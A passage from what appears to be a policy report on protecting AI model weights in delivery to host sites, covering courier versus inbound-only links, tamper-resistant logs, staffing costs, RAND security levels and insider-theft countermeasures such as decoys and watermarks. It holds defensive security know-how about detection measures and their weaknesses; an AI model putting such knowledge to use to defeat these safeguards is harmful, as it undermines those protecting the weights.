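If the weights are decrypted late, stealing them in transit is about equally hard on either route, so the choice depends more on tampering and upkeep. Encryption also removes much of the guard's advantage for weights, because the guard can do little with an encrypted file except check its signature.

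Automatic logs have little value if the people they record can delete them, as Schulte did. For SL4, RAND recommends sending the logs through a data diode to a separate network, where the administrator of the monitored system can't edit them. This would be a sensible addition to any guarded link and to the staging machine on a courier route.

Staffing depends mostly on the number of deliveries. If each courier delivery takes four people one day, 48 deliveries a year take 192 working days, which is less than one full-time job. Administering a link to four sites would probably take more than that on its own. But if the same four sites needed a patch every working day, couriers would make about 1,000 trips a year, which would take 4,000 working days, or roughly 18 full-time jobs.

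For most hosts, the best arrangement is probably to send full models by courier and to send patches and small classifiers over an inbound-only link, although the host then has to secure two routes. A host that uses a classified cloud region with an approved gateway may reasonably send everything through the gateway, since adding couriers would put more people in contact with the weights.

### The price of the higher levels

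Dual authorisation and split keys are cheap compared with reaching a whole security level. For SL3, RAND suggests that an AI company's security team should have at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the company's staff, whichever is larger. For SL4, it suggests about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of state-backed hackers. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, later proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

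The experts disagreed about whether the top security levels are worth the money. Some thought SL3 controls would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Measures that would slow down ordinary work were the most disputed. This disagreement is a reason to start with controls that are useful under either view, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and allowing fewer people to make copies.

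Some measures against insiders cost very little. RAND cites a Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40 per cent of cases that led to a conviction for taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. If staff had had an easy way to report concerns, and someone had been responsible for following them up, a colleague's question about Snowden's full network drive might have led to an investigation. RAND also suggests planting a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when opened, though many of its experts thought decoys ineffective.

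A developer could also put a hidden mark in the weights to identify the source of a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues found such marks cheap and reasonably robust. If the developer marked each host's copy differently, it could trace a stolen model that turned up later to one delivery, which might deter an insider who knew about the marks. Each host's copy would then have a different hash and need its own signed manifest. The mark would not help if the thief kept the model hidden, as a foreign intelligence service probably would.
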